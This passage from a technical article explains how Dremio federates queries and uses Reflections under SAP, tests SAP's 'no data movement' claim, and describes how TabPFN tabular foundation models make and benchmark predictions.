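6. Dremio returns the list of customers to the program that asked for it.

Such planners use large collections of rewriting rules. *Apache Calcite* (Begoli, Camacho-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source planning framework with hundreds of these rules. Apache Hive, Flink and other data systems use the framework.

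Pushdown determines how much data crosses the network. The table shows what the haulier's database would send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, ignoring overheads. The estimates are based on 50,000 customers and a total of 12 bytes for a customer number and one other figure.

| Work done at the source | Rows sent | Data sent | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 million | 20 GB | 160 seconds |
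| Filter | 2 million | 200 MB | 1.6 seconds |
| Filter, and only two columns | 2 million | 24 MB | 0.2 seconds |
| Filter, and a count for each customer | 50,000 at most | 0.6 MB | 0.005 seconds |

*Reducing the Cross-Model Tax* (2026) explains that these savings depend on the source, because a planner can push a filter down only if the source supports the filter's operations and data types. Otherwise Dremio has to fetch all 20 GB and discard 99% of it. The planner also has to translate queries for the source. In *Dremio query forming*, a thread on Dremio's user forum, vincent_mayer asked why Dremio had rewritten a query before sending it to a PostgreSQL database. The reply was that Dremio converts queries into the database's own dialect because a user may have written something that PostgreSQL doesn't offer.

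Pushdown reduces network traffic, but the haulier's database still has to find the rows. If it has no suitable index, it reads the whole table from its own disks while also recording today's deliveries. Queries from hundreds of agents may slow a working database for the people who depend on it.

Research systems have tried other ways to join tables across databases, and all of them transfer rows. *Graywulf* (2013) describes a system that copies the necessary columns and rows into a temporary database before joining them. *SkyQuery* describes a federation of databases that collects an estimate of how many rows each member will return, then passes partial results from one member to the next. *Reducing the Cross-Model Tax* uses dependent joins, in which the engine reads one table first and uses its values to filter the other. If only 300 customers had unpaid invoices, the engine could send their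 customer numbers to the haulier's database and get back about 12,000 deliveries, or 1.2 MB.

### Reflections

A dashboard that runs the same query all day would fetch the same 200 MB each time. To avoid this, Dremio can store results in advance. Its *Optimize Performance* calls these stored results Reflections and describes two kinds. A raw Reflection is a copy of rows that may have fewer columns, be in a different order or already be joined to another table. An aggregate Reflection contains totals, counts and similar figures for groups of rows.

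An aggregate Reflection of the deliveries might have one row per customer and month, with the number of late deliveries in each. With 50,000 customers and 33 months, it would have at most 1.65 million rows, less than 1% of the original table. Dremio could also use it to calculate monthly totals by adding up the customers' counts. Dremio could not use it to answer a question about a single day, because the Reflection stores only monthly counts.

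Users don't have to know that a Reflection exists. The planner checks whether one could give the same result as the original tables, compares the computing resources each plan would need, and chooses the plan that needs fewer.

Keeping Reflections up to date is harder for outside databases than for Iceberg tables. Dremio can tell from an Iceberg table's metadata whether the table has changed, but for a database it relies on an expiry time the company sets. If the company refreshes the delivery Reflection every night, a late delivery recorded at ten in the morning will be missing from that afternoon's answers. An agent could then send Hallam a stern reminder about an invoice for goods that haven't arrived.

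Dremio can create and manage Reflections automatically, but only for Iceberg tables, Parquet files and views built on them, according to Dremio's *Autonomous Reflections*. It considers queries that take longer than a second and creates up to ten Reflections a day and 100 in all. For the haulier's database, an administrator would have to set up Reflections by hand.

Refreshing Reflections can also transfer a lot of data. Dremio's *Refresh Reflections* explains that the software reads only the changed data where it can and otherwise rebuilds the Reflection from scratch. Rebuilding a raw Reflection of all the deliveries would transfer 20 GB, as much as a hundred of the filtered queries above.

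### How an agent asks a question

Dremio's semantic layer is built around views, which are saved queries that users can treat as tables. Data engineers use views to add what Dremio calls "security and business meaning", and analysts can build further views on top. For example, an engineer could create a view that applies finance's rule for net revenue, which subtracts credit notes. Every report that used the view would then show net revenue of €29,050.

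An agent uses the same views. When the credit controller types the question about late deliveries, the agent looks for matching views and writes a SQL query. Dremio plans and runs this query like any other, using a Reflection if that takes less computation, and the agent puts the result into words. The agent can be Dremio's own or one built on another company's language model.

The views spare the agent from working out the company's definitions, but it still has to choose the right view. If it picks a view of planned delivery dates instead of actual ones, Dremio will run the query correctly, but the result won't answer the credit controller's question. The controller is unlikely to notice without seeing the SQL or knowing roughly what the answer should be.

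### Is "no data movement" true?

In May, SAP promised that with Iceberg as the foundation of SAP Business Data Cloud, "no data movement or format conversion will be necessary". Whether that is true depends on what counts as movement:

| Kind of movement | Does Dremio avoid it? |
| --- | --- |
| Copying a whole dataset before anyone can query it | Yes, if Dremio can connect to the source |
| Sending rows to answer a query | No, though pushdown reduces the amount |
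| Keeping Reflections | No, they are stored copies |
| Exporting SAP records from HANA or an ERP database into Iceberg tables | No |

SAP's statement is right about the first row of the table. A company that wants to combine invoices with the haulier's deliveries doesn't have to build and maintain a process that copies 20 GB into a warehouse, which saves a good deal of work.

Query results do move, possibly further than a customer expects. Dremio's hosted service does its planning and calculation in Dremio's own cloud account, so if the haulier's database is in its own building, the 2 million rows leave that building with each query. At SAP's press conference in May, Herzig stressed that closely regulated companies need to work with data on their own premises, according to CIO's *SAP to acquire data lakehouse vendor Dremio* (2026). Those companies would need the edition of Dremio that customers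 run themselves, or a similar arrangement from SAP.

Reflections contradict both parts of the promise because they copy data into Dremio's own Iceberg storage and can change its format. Dremio recommends raw Reflections in its documentation for "converting data from slow or non-columnar formats." Companies don't have to use Reflections, but without them they lose much of the speed that Dremio advertises.

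SAP's HANA database stores tables in its own format, so other engines can't open them the way they open Iceberg files. Dremio can query HANA directly through a connector, as it could before the deal. According to Dremio's *SAP HANA* documentation, Dremio supports HANA 2.0 but tested the connector on HANA Express, a small edition for developers. That test is weak evidence of how the connector would perform on a large company's ERP database.

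The other way is to export the records. SAP already does this for the data products in Business Data Cloud, which are ready-made sets of business data that it keeps as Parquet files. SAP (2026) calls sharing these files "zero-copy", meaning that nobody copies the data again after the export.

SAP's statement is correct for data already in Iceberg tables, which a program can join without conversion. But the SAP records and the haulier's deliveries do not start out in Iceberg tables, and putting them there requires both moving and converting them.

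### Does scattered data hold back AI projects?

SAP justifies buying Dremio by arguing that agents need data from both SAP and other systems, that scattered data stalls AI projects more than weak models do, and that Dremio removes the obstacle of scattered data.

SAP's first premise, the need for both kinds of data, is the easiest to accept. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CIO that most large SAP customers have a mix of old warehouses, regional databases and systems from companies they have bought.

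There is much less evidence that scattered data is the main reason projects stall. Futurum Group's *SAP's Dremio Acquisition Provides Agentic AI Data Foundation* cites the firm's survey, from the first half of 2026, of 830 people who make decisions about business software. Data integration and application management was the top technology priority for 26.8% of them, behind generative AI at 32.8%. The survey shows that many companies want to spend money on integration, but it didn't cover why their AI projects had failed, and a company might want better integration for reasons unrelated to AI.

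Channel Dive (2026) cites an estimate by Hitachi Vantara that problems with data infrastructure waste $108 billion of AI spending a year. Hitachi Vantara sells data storage, so it has an interest in a high figure. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only data problems, so it can't show that they cost more than unsuitable models. A better test would be to ask the people who worked on a sample of stalled projects what went wrong, and to include the model among the possible answers.

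SAP sometimes blames the data, but in the Prior Labs announcement it found fault with language models. In April, Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, said that agents often lack a full understanding of business data and processes. An agent could have that problem even if all of a company's data were in one place.

CIO notes that Dremio does not fix data that are outdated or come from unreliable sources. If support staff log only half of Hallam's complaints, a federated query will return only that half. If sales and finance disagree about credit notes, they can record a rule in the semantic layer, but they still have to decide which rule is right. Forrester's *SAP Is Targeting The AI Data Control Plane* similarly argues that a company using open formats still needs a single authority for what its data mean.

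Herzig's claim that Dremio "eliminates that bottleneck" is therefore too strong. Dremio can save months of work for a company whose records are sound but scattered. It will do much less for one that has not yet agreed on its definitions or fixed how its staff enter data.

### Why SAP wanted more than Databricks and Snowflake

SAP could already share data with two much larger platforms. Databricks runs inside Business Data Cloud as a service called SAP Databricks, where, according to Databricks, SAP's data products appear automatically through Delta Sharing. A Delta Sharing server checks the recipient's permissions and provides temporary links to the Parquet files, which the recipient's engine reads directly. Users can send predictions back to Business Data Cloud for planning and reporting.

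SAP made a similar agreement with Snowflake in November 2025. Snowflake (2025) announced that SAP customers can buy Snowflake as an extension of Business Data Cloud, and that the connector for existing Snowflake users shares data in both directions.

These arrangements work well for data already in one of the connected platforms. The haulier's Oracle database is in none of them, so someone would first have to copy the delivery records into Databricks or Snowflake, or set up that platform's own connection to Oracle. Flavio Villanustre, head of information security at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told CIO that Dremio's advantage is access to data in place, though this may be slower. Gogia thought the contrast too sharp, because Databricks and Snowflake have both invested heavily in reaching outside data, but agreed that Dremio starts from the assumption that a company's data are spread out.

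The partnerships also left SAP without a lakehouse engine of its own. Shashi Bellamkonda of Info-Tech Research Group regards the Dremio purchase as a late correction, since SAP could have developed its own Iceberg technology years ago. Aman Mahapatra of the consultancy Tribeca Softtech argued that buying either Databricks or Snowflake would have alienated the other's customers. Harikishore Sreenivasalu, who runs the consultancy Aarini, said both would now be far too expensive.

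Sreenivasalu also called Dremio a "new entrant" whose security needs to mature, and advised companies to stay with their current platform for now. Dremio is only two years younger than Databricks, so age is a weak argument, but it is much smaller and has less experience running very large systems.

Dremio's documentation states that Dremio is not a machine learning platform and does not process continuous streams of data. Databricks offers both, which gives SAP a practical reason to keep it as a partner. For ordinary queries, though, customers may pay for two products that do the same job, and Forrester advises them to decide which work belongs on which platform. Whatever SAP says about its partners today, Mahapatra expects it to steer new AI work towards Business Data Cloud by the first half of 2027.

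### What SAP has delivered since July

SAP has continued to add sharing links since it completed the purchase on 6 July. Three weeks later, a connection to Google's data warehouse became available to all customers (Shah and Bungert, 2026, *Announcing general availability of SAP Business Data Cloud Connect for BigQuery*). SAP plans a link to Amazon's Athena query service for the first half of 2027, according to its May product guide (SAP, 2026). Neither link depends on Dremio.

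At its TechEd conference in October, SAP presented Dremio's engine mostly as a plan. It announced that it was adding a federated query engine that "will enable" access without moving or copying data, but gave no release date. As with the Knowledge Graph, that wording is hard to reconcile with Herzig's statement, which Tredger quotes, that the platform was available "with all its capabilities". In November, Monitor reported that the engine had already given SAP direct access to Oracle, SQL Server, PostgreSQL and MongoDB. Monitor may have meant Dremio's separate product, which can query outside databases. SAP's announcement is the better guide to what customers can use inside Business Data Cloud.

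The wider partnership with Databricks is also unfinished. It centres on SAP Application Data Foundation, a service that will let customers use SAP application data in the processing engine of their choice. EconoTimes' *Databricks says SAP customer produces analyses five times faster* reports that Databricks gave no release date. According to Databricks, companies have usually had to build their own systems to extract SAP data, and these can lose information about the business processes behind the records. The new service is meant to spare companies that work, including those still running older SAP software on their own premises.

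The fivefold gain comes from SAF-Holland, a maker of truck components that uses SAP Databricks to combine more than 100 million customer, delivery and material records. Databricks didn't explain how it measured the gain. SAF-Holland also predicts how reliable its customers' delivery schedules will be, so at least one manufacturer already does this kind of work on SAP's platform with Databricks.

Dremio's hosted service currently runs only on Amazon's cloud. Customers on Microsoft's or Google's cloud have to install and run Dremio themselves or wait for SAP's version.

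## How a tabular foundation model makes a prediction

After Dremio has joined the invoices and deliveries into one table, an agent still needs an estimate of a value the table doesn't yet contain, such as how late Hallam will pay invoice 4104. The older approach is to train a separate model for each table and question, usually using gradient-boosted trees.

A decision tree sorts rows by simple tests, such as whether an invoice is over €5,000, and makes one prediction for each resulting group. The software fits a small tree to the settled invoices, fits another to the remaining errors, and continues until it has hundreds of trees. It then adds up their outputs. An analyst must also choose settings such as the number and depth of the trees, usually by trying many combinations on part of the data and checking each on the rest. Liu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete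 Choice Estimation* that this work must be repeated whenever the dataset or the target changes.

TabPFN avoids this through in-context learning. The network takes the settled invoices and the open one as a single input and calculates a prediction in one pass, without changing its parameters (the numbers set during training). Language models work similarly when a prompt includes a few solved examples before a new question.

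A fixed network can do this because its training consisted of the same task, filling in missing values, repeated on millions of artificial tables.

### Averaging over explanations

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network, a type of model that Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. Such a network approximates a Bayesian prediction. Bayesian methods start with a set of possible explanations for the data and give each one a probability before looking at any of it. These probabilities are the prior.

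Suppose a supplier has two types of customer. Careful payers pay 20% of their invoices late, slow payers pay 60% late, and each type makes up half of the customers. A new customer has paid four invoices, the first three late and the last on time.

| | Careful payer | Slow payer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability beforehand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of these four payments | 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064 | 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.0864 |
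| Probability afterwards | 0.069 | 0.931 |
| Chance that the next invoice is late | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The third line follows from Bayes' theorem. Both types were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of a slow payer is now 0.0864 ÷ (0.0064 + 0.0864) = 0.931. The supplier still can't be sure of the type, so the prediction averages over both: 0.069 × 0.2 + 0.931 × 0.6 = 0.572.

That is well below the 75% of invoices this customer has paid late so far, because four invoices are little evidence and the prior contains no customer who pays late more than 60% of the time.

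The general formula is the same weighted average:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, t) × p(t | D), summed over all explanations t

D is the set of labelled rows, x is the known columns of the new row, and y is the value to predict. The first factor is an explanation's prediction for the new row, and the second is the probability of that explanation given the data.

Anyone can do this on paper with two explanations, but a real table has endless possible ones, because days late could depend on any combination of columns in any number of ways. Statisticians often use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a large sample of explanations in proportion to their probability and averages their predictions. It can be accurate but slow, and it has to run again for each new table. A prior-data fitted network does the slow computation once, during training.

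### Learning the average from artificial tables

Müller and colleagues train the network by repeating these steps:

1. A program draws an explanation at random from the prior and uses it to generate a table.
2. It hides the labels of some rows.
3. The network receives the remaining labels and all the other columns, and outputs a probability for each possible value of a hidden label.
4. The program calculates the loss, −log q(y | x, D), where q is the probability that the network gave to the true value.
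5. It adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make the loss smaller.

The loss is 0.105 if the network gave the true value a probability of 0.9 and 2.303 if it gave 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

The network never receives the explanation behind a table, only the table. Counting shows why it arrives at the Bayesian answer anyway. Suppose the program generates 100,000 tables of five invoices each from the two types of customer and hides whether the fifth invoice was late. On average, the numbers come out like this:

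| Tables | Careful payer | Slow payer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Three of the first four invoices late | 1,280 | 17,280 | 18,560 |
| Three of the first four late, and the fifth also late | 256 | 10,368 | 10,624 |

The network can't tell the 18,560 tables in the middle line apart, so it has to give the same probability q for all of them. (The order of the four invoices makes no difference, because Müller and colleagues leave out the position signals that language models use.) The fifth invoice is late in 10,624 of these tables, or 57.2%. The average loss is therefore −(0.572 log q + 0.428 log(1 − q)):

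| Network's answer q | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.572 | 0.683 |
| 0.75 | 0.757 |
| 0.9 | 1.045 |

The loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.572, the probability that Bayes' theorem gave. Müller and colleagues prove that the same holds for any prior. For a given table and new row, the expected loss equals the uncertainty in the true probabilities p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the network's prediction q is from p. The network can't change the uncertainty. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the exact Bayesian prediction gives the lowest expected loss.

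The proof assumes that the network can represent the exact answer and that training finds it. Neither is certain in practice, so Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes, a family of random smooth curves for which a formula gives the exact prediction. The network's averages and confidence ranges were almost identical to the exact ones and got closer with more training tables. On a harder version with no exact formula, the network was more accurate than two established approximations and more than 200 times as fast as either. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a trained network came very close to the exact Bayesian method in a similar test on another statistical problem.

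These tests used data from the same prior as the training tables. They are good evidence that a network can do the Bayesian calculation, but they don't show whether the prior suits a company's invoices.

### Where the artificial tables come from

The method needs no formula for the prior, only a program that can generate tables from it. Prior Labs uses random structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on its causes and on chance. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the program makes each table as follows:

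1. It draws the size of the table and other general properties.
2. It draws a random diagram of arrows between variables, with no loops, so that no variable is a cause of itself.
3. It fills in the variables that have no causes with random values, then works along the arrows and calculates each further variable from its causes plus random noise.
4. It picks some of the variables as columns and one as the target.
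5. It applies some final processing to the table.

Described in terms of invoices, one such model might start with a customer's cash reserves and the size of an order. The order size determines the invoice amount. Days late then rise with the amount and fall with the cash reserves, plus some random noise. The program might use order size and amount as columns and days late as the target, and leave out the cash reserves. The network then has to predict late payment without one of its main causes, as a supplier does when it can't see Hallam's bank account. The artificial variables are actually unnamed numbers and categories, and most of the random models resemble nothing in business.

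Prior Labs has widened the range of training tables with each version. As Liu and Zhang explain, the first TabPFN learned from a mixture of causal models and randomly weighted neural networks, with simpler models drawn more often. For TabPFN-3, Prior Labs added tables with a time order, tables with a spatial layout, and tasks in which the new rows lie outside the range of the labelled ones. It trained the final model on more than eight trillion tokens, the units of data the network processes. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes further additions, including columns with many categories and tables in which the new rows belong to a different group from the labelled ones. Both occur in ERP data, where a customer number can take thousands of values and a company may want predictions for a subsidiary it has just bought.

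Artificial tables are practical for business use because the supply is unlimited and a model trained only on them contains no real company's records. Real-TabPFN-2.5 is an exception, since Prior Labs trained it further on real datasets. A customer's rows are part of the input for a prediction and don't change the model.

TabPFN's predictions aren't causal, even though its training tables were generated from causal models. If a company sends reminders mainly to customers who tend to pay late, its records will show more late payment where a reminder was sent, and the model will reproduce that pattern. To estimate a reminder's effect, an analyst can make two predictions for the same invoice, one from past invoices with a reminder and one from those without, and compare them. The comparison is most reliable if the company chose at random whom to remind. Prior Labs has tested TabPFN for this use,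 but the analyst has to set up the comparison.

### When real data fall outside the prior

Suppose the new customer pays 75% of invoices late. The two-type prior doesn't include such a customer. As invoices accumulate, the probability that the customer is a slow payer approaches 1, so the prediction approaches 60%, and more invoices won't correct it. By then, simply calculating the share of invoices paid late would give a figure close to 75%.

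The same limit applies in theory to TabPFN, though its prior is much broader. Liu and Zhang cite a 2023 analysis by Thomas Nagler, who showed that such a network's predictions become steadier as the labelled rows increase, but approach the truth only if the prior gives enough weight to the process that produced the data. In *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026), Lv, Mao and colleagues prove that the average error of a predictor tied to its training prior can't fall below a minimum, however many rows the user supplies, and that this minimum grows with the share of tasks outside the prior. The proof assumes that those tasks differ from everything inside the prior by at least a fixed margin, so it provides little information about tasks just outside the prior.

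Lv and colleagues consider people who change their data to influence the model. For example, a loan applicant who knows that a bank's model favours high incomes may overstate their income. TabPFN's accuracy fell as the share of such applicants grew. This is a problem for credit decisions, and it also affects other models. Gradient-boosted trees fitted to older, honest applications would also make errors on the altered ones.

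Liu and Zhang's case is closer to everyday business data. They used TabPFN to predict which yogurt a shopper would buy, based on records of repeated purchases. It did not do well on the original table because it treated each row as a separate case, whereas shoppers compare the yogurts on the shelf and tend to have the same tastes from week to week. After Liu and Zhang rearranged the table so that the rows contained this information, TabPFN predicted better than the standard Bayesian method for such data and ran 16 times as fast. Most of the gain came from showing which purchases belonged to the same shopper.

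Invoices can have the same problem. If Hallam has enough cash to pay only one of three bills, whether it pays invoice 4104 on time depends on the other two. A column showing the total Hallam owes would add the missing fact to each row.

ERP data also need rearranging because they come in many linked tables, while TabPFN takes a single one. A separate Prior Labs tool, TabPFN-Rel, builds that table from a linked database. In its tests, the company first removed everything recorded after the prediction date. Invoice data need the same step, because including complaints from after the due date would make the predictions look better than they could be in real use.

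TabPFN can sometimes handle tables outside the range of its training data. Version 2 was meant for tables of up to 10,000 rows. *Chunked TabPFN* (Sergazinov and Yin, 2025) tested it on larger ones without retraining, and on average its predictions kept improving up to 100,000 rows for categories and about 20,000 for numbers. A company can't easily inspect the prior to see whether its own tables fit, but it can hide the outcomes of some settled invoices, have TabPFN predict them, and compare the errors with those of gradient-boosted trees.

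### From one token per row to one per cell, and back

TabPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It turns its input into tokens, each a list of numbers, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer uses attention, which compares a token with other tokens, gives those others weights that add up to 1, and mixes their contents into the original token in proportion to the weights. The prediction for the open invoice can therefore depend mostly on the settled invoices that are relevant to it.

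In a language model, a token is a word or part of one. What counts as a token in a table is less obvious, and Prior Labs and its founders have changed their definition twice.

| Version | Year | What a token represents | Most rows | Most columns | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN | 2022 | A row | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| Version 2 | 2025 | A cell | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
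| 2.5 | 2025 | A cell | 50,000 | 2,000 | 10–11 million |
| 3 | 2026 | A row | 1 million | 200 | 53–58 million |
| 3.5 | 2026 | A row | 1 million | 6,000 | 220 million |

Sources differ on some of these limits. Sergazinov and Yin give 3,000 rows for the original TabPFN. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) gives 50,000 rows for that version, while the company's later reports give 100,000. In the May report on TabPFN-3, the row limit falls as the number of columns rises, from 1 million rows at 200 columns to 100,000 at 2,000 columns and 1,000 at 20,000 columns. The September report on version 3.5 gives TabPFN-3 a higher limit of 1 million rows and 2,000 columns. The lower figures are safer because they come from the reports that introduced each version.

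*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) notes that the limits are also soft. A larger table may still work, and a table within the limits may be a poor fit. Prior Labs found that other neural networks, tuned for each dataset, still outperformed TabPFN-3.5 on large tables.

The original TabPFN compressed each row into one token straight away. It handled only clean, numerical columns and could predict only categories, such as "late" or "on time".

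Version 2 gave each cell its own token, although in practice it grouped columns in pairs to save computation. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes its 12 blocks of layers, which alternate between two kinds of attention. Attention within a column compares the €5,600 on invoice 4104 with the other amounts, while attention within a row combines that amount with the customer and the due date. The unknown number of days late also has a token, which starts as a placeholder. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) explains that the network derives its prediction from this token after the last layer. Version 2 could also predict numbers and handle missing values, and it was far more accurate than the original. TabPFN-2.5 kept the design but used 18 to 24 layers and grouped columns in threes.

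Tokens for cells are expensive in a large table, so TabPFN-3 went back to rows. Unlike the original, it prepares each row carefully before compressing it:

1. It processes each column separately to put every value in context, for example whether €5,600 is a large amount for this company. To save work, it compares the values with 128 summary points for the column instead of with one another.
2. It combines the columns of each row into a single list of 512 numbers.
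3. It passes these lists through 24 layers in which rows attend to rows. The settled invoices attend to one another, and the open invoice attends to the settled ones.

Prior Labs adapted much of this design from TabICL, a rival model. The company acknowledges that the list of 512 numbers may be too short to preserve what matters about each row when a table has both very many rows and very many columns.

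Version 3.5 doubles the list to 1,024 numbers. It also gives the network more information about each cell, including the cell's rank within its column. Invoice 4104, for €5,600, is larger than one of the three settled invoices (€12,400, €3,150 and €8,900), so its rank is one third. If the largest invoice were for €12 million instead, the rank would be the same, but on an ordinary scale the other amounts would be squeezed together near zero. Prior Labs also now trains one model to predict both categories and numbers, where earlier versions needed two.

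To predict a category, TabPFN-3 and 3.5 use attention once more and take a weighted vote among the labelled rows. Suppose the weights for four settled invoices are 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, and the two with the highest weights were paid late. The predicted probability of late payment is then 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. TabPFN-3 averages several such votes and can choose among up to 160 categories, up from 10 in version 2.

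A column's position can affect the result slightly, so TabPFN normally makes eight passes with the table arranged differently each time and combines the predictions.

### What more rows cost

A company that uses gradient-boosted trees does most of the computing before the first prediction. With a prior-data fitted network, as d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, the cost moves to the prediction itself. Prior Labs gives typical times from TabArena, a collection of 51 test datasets, for TabPFN-3 and for CatBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees:

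| | Preparation, per 1,000 labelled rows | Prediction, per 1,000 new rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost with standard settings | 6.8 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| CatBoost after tuning | 1,658 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| TabPFN-3 | 2.3 seconds | 0.74 seconds |

The comparison is rough, because Prior Labs timed its own model and took the CatBoost figures from TabArena's published results. Still, TabPFN-3 saves nearly half an hour of tuning per 1,000 rows and then takes about nine times as long as CatBoost to predict. That tradeoff works very well for a company that makes a few thousand predictions a day from a moderately sized table.

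It gets worse as the table grows, because attention compares every labelled row with every other. Ten times as many rows mean a hundred times as many comparisons. In versions with cell tokens, the network also repeats the comparisons for each group of columns. For a table with 30 columns, a single layer makes roughly this many comparisons between rows:

| Labelled rows | TabPFN-2.5 (ten groups of three columns) | TabPFN-3 (one token per row) |
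| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 1 million | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |

Going back to row tokens therefore reduces the computation by a factor of ten here, and by a factor of a hundred for a table with 300 columns. It doesn't change how the computation grows with the number of rows.

Memory was a separate, easier problem. Sergazinov and Yin computed version 2's attention in blocks, so the graphics card never had to hold all the comparisons at once. This takes the same amount of computation and gives the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences. TabPFN-3 uses a related method in its early stages, which lets it fit a million rows on one card.

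TabPFN-3 took about 107 seconds to make one pass over a million labelled rows on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre card. The usual eight passes would take about 14 minutes if run one after another. Unless steps were taken to avoid it, the network would have to process all million rows again for the next request.

TabPFN can avoid this with a cache, which stores the intermediate results for the labelled rows. In Prior Labs' tests, TabPFN-3 took between 0.1 and 3 milliseconds per row with the cache when it made 100 predictions at a time. For a million labelled rows, the cache takes up about 7 GB per pass, or 56 GB for all eight. The cache is valid only for a fixed set of labelled rows, so when Hallam pays another invoice, the company has to rebuild the cache to include the new payment. A nightly rebuild would be enough for payment forecasts, but fraud detection might need faster updates.

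A company can also give the model fewer rows. Zeldes (2026) tested this on 38 datasets in *Closing the Context Gap*. The model lost substantial accuracy, but a small correction to the network's internal values recovered part of it. With the correction and a tenth of the rows, TabPFN-3 typically did as well as it would have without the correction on a little over twice as many rows. Fitting the correction takes seconds to minutes on an ordinary computer.

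Prior Labs offers another solution, called distillation, which uses TabPFN's predictions to train a small neural network or a set of decision trees for one particular table. The small model runs on an ordinary processor in under a millisecond. Creditplus Bank, a German lender, plans to use distilled models to help decide on car loans. Distillation is practical, but it requires a separate model for each table, which in-context learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

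TabPFN-3.5 takes up to twice as long as TabPFN-3 on large tables because its lists are longer, though a single cached prediction takes the same time. Prior Labs also released TabPFN-3.5-Fast, which is up to three times as fast as TabPFN-3 and slightly less accurate than the full TabPFN-3.5.

### A distribution instead of a single number

To predict a number, such as days late, TabPFN divides the possible values into bins and outputs a probability for each. The method goes back to Müller and colleagues, who observed that neural networks are better at choosing among categories than at describing a continuous curve. They set the boundaries so that each bin was equally likely in the artificial data, which makes the bins narrow where values are common. TabPFN-3 uses 5,000 bins. With only six, the output for invoice 4104 might look like this:

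| Days late | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | 10% | 10% |
| 5–10 | 15% | 25% |
| 10–15 | 20% | 45% |
| 15–20 | 30% | 75% |
| 20–30 | 15% | 90% |
| 30–60 | 10% | 100% |

The usual summaries can be calculated from this table. The average, taking the middle of each bin, is about 17 days. The median is just under 16 days, because the running total passes 50% early in the fourth bin. There is a 75% chance that Hallam will be more than ten days late and a 90% chance that it will pay within 30 days of the due date. An agent could use the 75% figure to decide whether to send a reminder, while a treasurer who needs enough cash for salaries would plan with the 30 days. Both figures come from the same pass through the network, whereas some older methods need a separate model for each threshold.

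The bins are most useful when there are two likely outcomes. Hallam may pay on the due date if it accepts the goods, or a month later if it disputes them. If both are equally likely, the average is 15 days late, even though Hallam is unlikely to pay then. A model that outputs only the average would give the treasurer that date, while TabPFN can show one peak at zero days late and another at 30.

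## How accurate tabular foundation models are

Researchers measure a model's accuracy by hiding answers they already know. A supplier with 9,000 settled invoices could give the model 6,000 of them, have it predict how late the other 3,000 (the held-out rows) were paid, and compare its predictions with the records. A single split may happen to suit one model, so researchers repeat the test with other rows held out.

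*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark used in most of the comparisons below. The benchmark has 51 datasets, 38 for predicting a category and 13 for predicting a number, and its maintainers keep a public ranking up to date. It holds out a third of the rows at a time for testing. With repeats, there are 594 tests on categories and 222 on numbers, according to *Thinking in Depth* (2026).

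*Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, lists the error measures that TabArena uses:

| What the model predicts | Measure | What it means for invoices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | ROC AUC | The chance that the model ranks a random late invoice above a random punctual one |
| One of several categories | Log loss | The penalty for giving the true category a low probability |
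| A number | Root mean squared error | The typical error in days, with large errors counting extra |

A model might give two late invoices probabilities of lateness of 0.8 and 0.4, and two punctual ones 0.5 and 0.1. The late invoice gets the higher probability in three of the four late-punctual pairs, so the model's ROC AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. When a model predicts a number of days and is off by 2 and 14, its mean absolute error is 8 days, but its root mean squared error is √((4 + 196) ÷ 2) = 10 days.

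Results also depend on how much effort goes into each model. *Position* reports that researchers see a model's full potential only when they combine several tuned versions of it, so a fair test should compare TabPFN with models that have also been tuned and combined. The hardest system to beat is usually AutoGluon, which automatically trains many kinds of models on a dataset, for up to four hours at its "extreme" setting, and combines them. AutoGluon 1.5 includes TabPFN version 2 among its models, so it isn't a purely conventional baseline.

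### What an Elo gap means

TabArena turns all these results into one rating per method with Elo, a system from chess. A gap of 400 points means that the *TabArena* maintainers expect the higher-rated method to win ten times for each loss. The general formula is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400)):

| Elo gap | Expected share of wins |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

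A model wins a comparison if its error is lower, however small the difference. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Google's tabular model, gives both ratings and errors. On the 13 datasets where models predict numbers, TabPFN-3's rating is 243 points higher than that of a tuned RealMLP, one of the best conventional neural networks for tables. That gap corresponds to winning 80% of the time, but TabPFN-3's average error is only 3.4% lower. If RealMLP's payment forecasts were typically off by 10 days, those of a model with that advantage would be off by 9.7. On the datasets where models predict categories, a gap of 205 points corresponds to 9.6% lower error.

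For many companies, the time a foundation model saves on tuning is probably worth more than the added accuracy. A finance department would hardly notice a difference of a third of a day, though a lender that makes a million decisions a year might well notice 10% fewer errors.

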